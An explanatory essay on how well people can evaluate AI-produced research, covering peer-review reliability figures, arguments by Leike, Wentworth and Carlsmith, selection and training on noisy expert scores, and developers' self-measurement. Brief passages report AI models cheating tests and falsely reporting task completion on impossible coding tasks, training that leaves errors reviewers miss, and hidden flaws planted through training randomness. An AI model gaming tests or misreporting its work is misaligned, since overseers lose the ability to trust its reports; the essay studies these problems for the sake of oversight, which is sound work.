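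In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so no reviewer had to read it all. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture, because software can't check that. Mathematicians had long agreed that the hypothesis was important, but an AI can also prove theorems that nobody asked for, whose importance is a matter of opinion.

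Anyone with the code can rerun a computer experiment. In Kanke's study of small AI-designed experiments, 412 of 415 ran without error on a fresh machine and produced a number. But the reruns used the original code, so they could not show whether that code tested the hypothesis. Having someone else write new code to replicate the experiment is a stronger check.

Some research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, also has measurable results. In August 2026, Anthropic described AI agents that looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models. The agents' best method against deception beat ideas from experienced researchers. It also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit of the model's behaviour over long conversations. These extra tests matter because an agent might raise a benchmark score without making a model more honest.

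Other alignment research is conceptual, which in Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) means that people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. An example is the overall case that a new AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that experiments can't settle that case because nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to run substitute tests and judge how much the results mean.

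Even checkable research has parts that no one can check before reviewers have to decide. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, sorted ten common review criteria by how much reliable evidence exists at that point. Reviewers can check fairly well whether a paper reports everything it should, but they have limited evidence on whether it is sound or reproducible, and no reliable standard for its novelty or importance.

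### The argument that evaluating is easier than producing

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that people don't have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could build an AI that does alignment research and concentrate on checking its work. That helps only if checking takes much less effort than doing the research, and Leike gave examples from many fields where it does. For instance, spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in themselves, and customers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one.

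Leike's example from academic research was NeurIPS, where writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet two committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and "agree on accepting oral/spotlight-rated papers 94% of the time".

Both figures look less impressive next to chance. At NeurIPS in 2021, committees choosing by lottery would have agreed on 65% of papers. The 94% figure mostly counts papers that neither committee picked for an honour. Each committee picked only about 3%, so committees choosing by lottery would also have agreed about 94% of the time. It is more useful to look at how often one committee accepted a paper that the other had honoured. In the data from Beygelzimer and colleagues, this happened for only 28 of the 54 honours the committees gave out between them (52%).

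That is still more than twice the overall acceptance rate of 23%, so Leike is right that reviewers can learn something about months of work in a few hours. But sorting papers is easier than certifying that one is sound. Most untrained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial rejected a flawed paper but missed most of its errors, and an overseer who wants to act on an AI's result also needs to know about the errors that reviewers miss.

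Leike also argued that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. That seems right, but a field can be slow to recognise good work, as biologists were with Mendel's.

Leike named two cases in which evaluation may be much harder. One is work made to deceive the evaluator. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training a model can plant a hidden flaw in it, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick would miss it. The other is work the evaluator can't test in practice, such as code that may be too dangerous to run.

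By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and was more optimistic overall, but reported in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers had made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria. Leike suggested working around such tasks by making more goals measurable, letting models try many ideas, and replicating the most interesting results many times. A reader replied to the essay with the objection that closely related models may repeat the same subtle errors. The reader also pointed out that judgement can't be confined to a few tasks, because a model writing ordinary research code constantly decides what to plot and which patterns to report.

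### Wentworth's objections

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the examples of easy evaluation are a biased sample. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the counterexample that writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can tell whether any given program will stop.

Commenters on the post replied that an evaluator doesn't have to accept every valid program. If it isn't obvious that a program stops, the evaluator can send it back and ask for a simpler one. This is a good reply for overseers, who can also ask an AI for clearer proofs or simpler experiments. It works less well for novel ideas, because an overseer who rejects everything unfamiliar penalizes novelty.

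The commenters also argued about peer review. One said that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. Another answered that confirming a specific flaw is usually easy once someone points it out, so AI critics could do the searching. The evidence supports both. Reviewers miss most planted errors, and AI reviewers find real and important problems that human reviewers overlooked. But confirming the flaws on a list doesn't rule out others.

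Wentworth's other objection is that the people commissioning the work don't understand it well enough. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* compares them to a client who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. Such a client can't choose a good expert or recognise a bad result, and can't learn by trial and error because the failures go unnoticed. Wentworth's main remedy is for the people overseeing the AI to learn more about alignment themselves, and he expects even partial knowledge to help.

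The human evidence partly supports this. In the medical-school competition, reviewers who worked further from a proposal's topic gave it higher scores, perhaps because they missed its flaws. Experts told to look for borrowed methods in AI proposals found cases that ordinary reviewers had missed. But the specialists chosen by Norwegian funders disagreed more than general panel members did, so an overseer who becomes an expert may still be unsure which other experts to believe.

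### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith is more hopeful than Wentworth, but only about some research. He divides research into work that improves a metric, "normal science" that experiments or mathematics can test, and conceptual work. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating the first two but a weak record of evaluating conceptual work. Philosophers, for example, still disagree about many old questions.

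Reviewers for the US National Science Foundation did not agree more about chemistry and physics than about economics, where controlled experiments are harder. They should have if experiments made individual reviewers more reliable. The success of the experimental sciences must therefore owe a lot to what happens after review, when other scientists try to use or repeat a result. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Experts widely accepted it until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity forced them to give it up.

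An organisation that acts on AI research right after the first review relies on a noisy judgement that has not yet been corrected by later work. That may be tolerable if a mistake wastes a week of computing. It is much more serious if the mistake is in an argument that a dangerous system is safe, because people may use the system before anyone finds the mistake.

Even the first review may be less reliable than usual for conceptual alignment research. Leike wrote in 2022 that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given conceptual work is real progress. No one seems to have measured how reliably they judge it by having separate committees review the same work, so a reliability figure such as 0.25 could be too high for this field.

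Carlsmith also notes that reviewers of human research rely on evidence about how people work. For example, they can usually assume that an author was trying to get the right answer. A detective may believe a detailed and consistent alibi because few people could invent one, but the same alibi would be much weaker evidence if inventing one were easy. An overseer of AI research therefore needs to know how a system produced its result and whether it behaves honestly on tasks that people can check.

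He proposes automating experimental alignment research first, then using it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. This plan depends on whether methods that succeed on checkable questions also succeed on uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure that directly without already being able to judge the uncheckable work.

### Choosing the best of 100 proposals

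AI systems can easily write many proposals, so an overseer may have experts score them all and pursue the one with the highest score. Suppose a system writes 100 proposals whose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best proposal will be about 2.5 points above average, and a perfect judge would choose it.

Suppose one reviewer with a reliability of 0.25 scores each proposal. If the consensus is correct, these scores correlate with quality at √0.25, or 0.5. The highest-scoring proposal will therefore be about 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 points above average, which is half of the possible gain and far better than choosing at random.

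The winner's score will greatly overstate its quality, however. Scores vary twice as much as quality in this example, so the top score will be about 5 points above the mean. Of those points, 1.25 come from quality and 3.75 from luck, so a second reviewer would, on average, score the same proposal only 1.25 points above the mean. This effect probably accounts for part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores in the Stanford execution study.

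More reviewers would help, but less if they make the same error. The last column below assumes that half of the variance in consensus quality comes from something irrelevant that appeals to every reviewer.

| Reviewers per proposal | Gain if the consensus is right | Gain if half of its variance is shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 1.34 |
| 12 | 2.24 | 1.59 |
| Unlimited | 2.51 | 1.77 |

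The gains are in standard deviations of true quality. With unlimited reviewers who share an error, the winner will also be 1.77 standard deviations above average in whatever misleads them.

Choosing the top-rated proposal from a larger pool can give a worse result if reviewers miss rare but serious flaws. Suppose one proposal in 100 has a hidden flaw that makes it look better to every reviewer than any sound proposal. A pool of ten has about a 10% chance of containing such a proposal, which would win. The chance rises to 63% for a pool of 100 and to almost 100% for a pool of 1,000.

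### Training on expert scores

Developers can also use expert scores to train a model. The model produces many pieces of research, experts score them, and training makes the model more likely to produce work like the pieces that scored well. Often a second model learns to predict the experts' scores and provides most of the scores used in training.

Noise in the scores slows this training. Suppose proposals that include a pilot study are truly 0.2 points better than those that don't. With perfect scores, developers would need about 200 proposals of each kind to measure that difference to within 0.2 points. With one reviewer of reliability 0.25 per proposal, they would need about 800, four times as many, but the better proposals would still score higher on average.

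If reviewers share a bias, training a model on their scores will reward the wrong behavior. For example, if reviewers give an extra 0.2 points to any proposal with a confident tone, the model will learn to sound confident, and training on more scores will only reinforce this. If reviewers mark down highly novel work, the model will learn to avoid it, and overseers may never see the novel proposals the model could have made.

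Unlike human authors, an AI system can be trained directly on reviewers' scores. Human authors do adapt to review, and early-career scientists who narrowly missed a European Research Council grant later published less highly novel work. But authors receive few reviews, and they also care about their own standards, their colleagues' opinions and whether their experiments work. The studies of human review therefore measured how well experts judge work that was less heavily optimised to please them than AI research could be.

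Bowkis and colleagues argue that training an AI on human approval will leave mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. Suppose a model's work contains 50 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, most of the remaining errors will be subtle.

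| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 45 |
| Errors reviewers catch | 50 | 9 |
| Errors reviewers miss | 50 | 41 |

The work has improved, since half of the errors are gone. But someone who counts only the errors that reviewers report will think it has improved by 82%, while the number of missed errors has fallen by just 18%. The reviewers' catch rate has also dropped from 50% to 18%, although they are as skilled as before. A catch rate measured on human papers could therefore greatly overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch in a trained AI's papers.

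AI may also make errors that reviewers don't expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test of whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name would reveal the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher probably wouldn't make that mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it.

Many current failures are easier to spot. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of attempts. Both models date from the first half of 2026. Because the tasks were impossible, the figures don't show how often AI research in general is wrong.

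Developers can look for this problem by keeping some reviewers and tests out of training. If scores rise in training but not with the separate reviewers, the model has probably learned to please particular judges. This check won't reveal a bias that the separate reviewers share with those used in training.

### More papers than reviewers can read

On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the largest site where scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more thin, narrow papers. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*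 (Jones, 2026) reports that debate about how to protect the scientific literature has sharpened since the cap.

More submissions are a problem even if their average quality stays the same, because each one gets fewer reviews. Suppose an organisation can get 400 reviews and wants to find one excellent proposal. The table uses the earlier example and assumes the consensus is correct.

| Proposals | Reviewers for each | Quality of the winner, in standard deviations above average |
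|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.90 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.90 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.74 |

Here, the organisation does better by ignoring 300 randomly chosen proposals than by having one person read each of the 400. It could do better still by reviewing all of them briefly and giving the most promising ones more reviewers.

Some rules filter out careless work with little effort. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension from arXiv if they submit unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that don't exist. Moderators can verify that kind of mistake, but its absence is only weak evidence that the research is good.

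Other proposals would have people review only some papers. In Texas A&M University's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026), Jay Maddock and Meg Patterson suggest that AI should review simpler studies, such as one-off surveys, while people review complex ones and a random sample of the AI tier. The random sample is the most valuable part because it includes papers that nobody thought suspicious. If human auditors found serious errors in five of 100 sampled papers, the rate across the tier would probably be between 2% and 11%, plus whatever the auditors missed. However, a simple study can have a surprising result, so sorting papers by method doesn't guarantee that people will see the novel ones.

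### How developers measure their own AI's research

Companies that build AI also want to know how much of their research it does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models.

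Those models might overrate Claude's part in the work, but a constant exaggeration wouldn't create growth on this scale. If the ratings were always 30% too high, the true August figure would be 20%, still a very large increase. The trend would be misleading only if the exaggeration had grown, for example because Claude had begun to describe its contributions more persuasively. People could help test that by rating a random sample from both months. The estimate also doesn't measure how good the work was, only who led it.

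Staff surveys have different problems. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February. METR thought the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is better evidence than a self-rating because outsiders made the estimate and based it on results. But Anthropic redacted most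 of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so other experts can't fully check the estimate. Progress on well-specified tasks is also weak evidence of whether AI can choose important research questions.

### Which remedy repairs which error

| Remedy | Error it can repair | Error it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Noise | Anything the reviewers share |
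| Experts close to the topic | Flaws and borrowed methods that outsiders miss | A novelty penalty shared across the field |
| Predictions fixed before results | Explanations invented afterwards | A badly chosen test |
| Independent replication | Lucky results and coding mistakes | A mistaken assumption behind every version |
| Tests on work of known quality | Misplaced trust in a reviewer or method | Errors unlike those in the test |

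An overseer can find out whether reviewers' scores vary widely by sending the same sample of AI work to two separate groups. If they do, the obvious remedy is to average the scores of more reviewers. A dependable average can take a dozen reviewers, so this makes sense mainly for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

Experts close to the topic are more useful for finding specific faults, which others can check, than for giving an overall score. A specialist's feeling that an unfamiliar idea is unpromising is harder to check and may reflect the habits of the field.

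Kanke's study shows how to record predictions before experiments are run. AI agents set a threshold for success in each experiment they proposed, estimated the chance of reaching it and ranked their proposals. A separate agent then attempted every experiment. The forecasts were more accurate than a simple base rate, but a fresh copy of the same model did about as well when given only the original paper and the proposals. The agents' top-ranked proposals matched the experiments AI auditors valued most more often than random picks would have, but there was no evidence that they were better than the proposal each agent had written down first.

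A fixed threshold can still give a misleading verdict. Four sets of proposals in the study tested nearly the same idea, and AI reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three required a difference of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth required eight and failed. Grading agents by their pass rate would have penalised the more demanding test.

Running the low-ranked experiments also shows whether the judges were wrong about them, which funders rarely learn. When an experiment needs less than an hour on one processor, as these did, an overseer can run a random sample of the rejected ones to test directly for a novelty penalty. This is much harder for research that takes years or needs patients.

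Replications are most valuable when they don't share a weakness. Suppose ten papers each have a 30% chance of being wrong about whether an AI system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all are wrong if it is, the chance is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this when an AI produces a large body of safety research, because the papers may share a model, its training data and its methods. A replication by a different company's model, or by people, is more valuable than several by copies of the model that wrote the original paper.

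Of the remedies here, only tests on work of known quality measure how far to trust the judges. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether AI assistance helps people find them. Both Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. also propose using finished research that a model could not have seen in training. Non-experts would work with the model to try to reach the right result, and researchers could compare different ways of checking the model's work.

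Such a test should include sound but highly novel work as well as flawed work. Otherwise, a judge could score very well by rejecting everything unfamiliar. The test might use surprising results that most experts doubted until later experiments confirmed them, along with equally surprising claims that failed. The people or models judging the work must not already know the outcomes. Conceptual alignment research has few settled answers to draw on, so the tests will be weakest in the area where overseers depend most on expert judgement.
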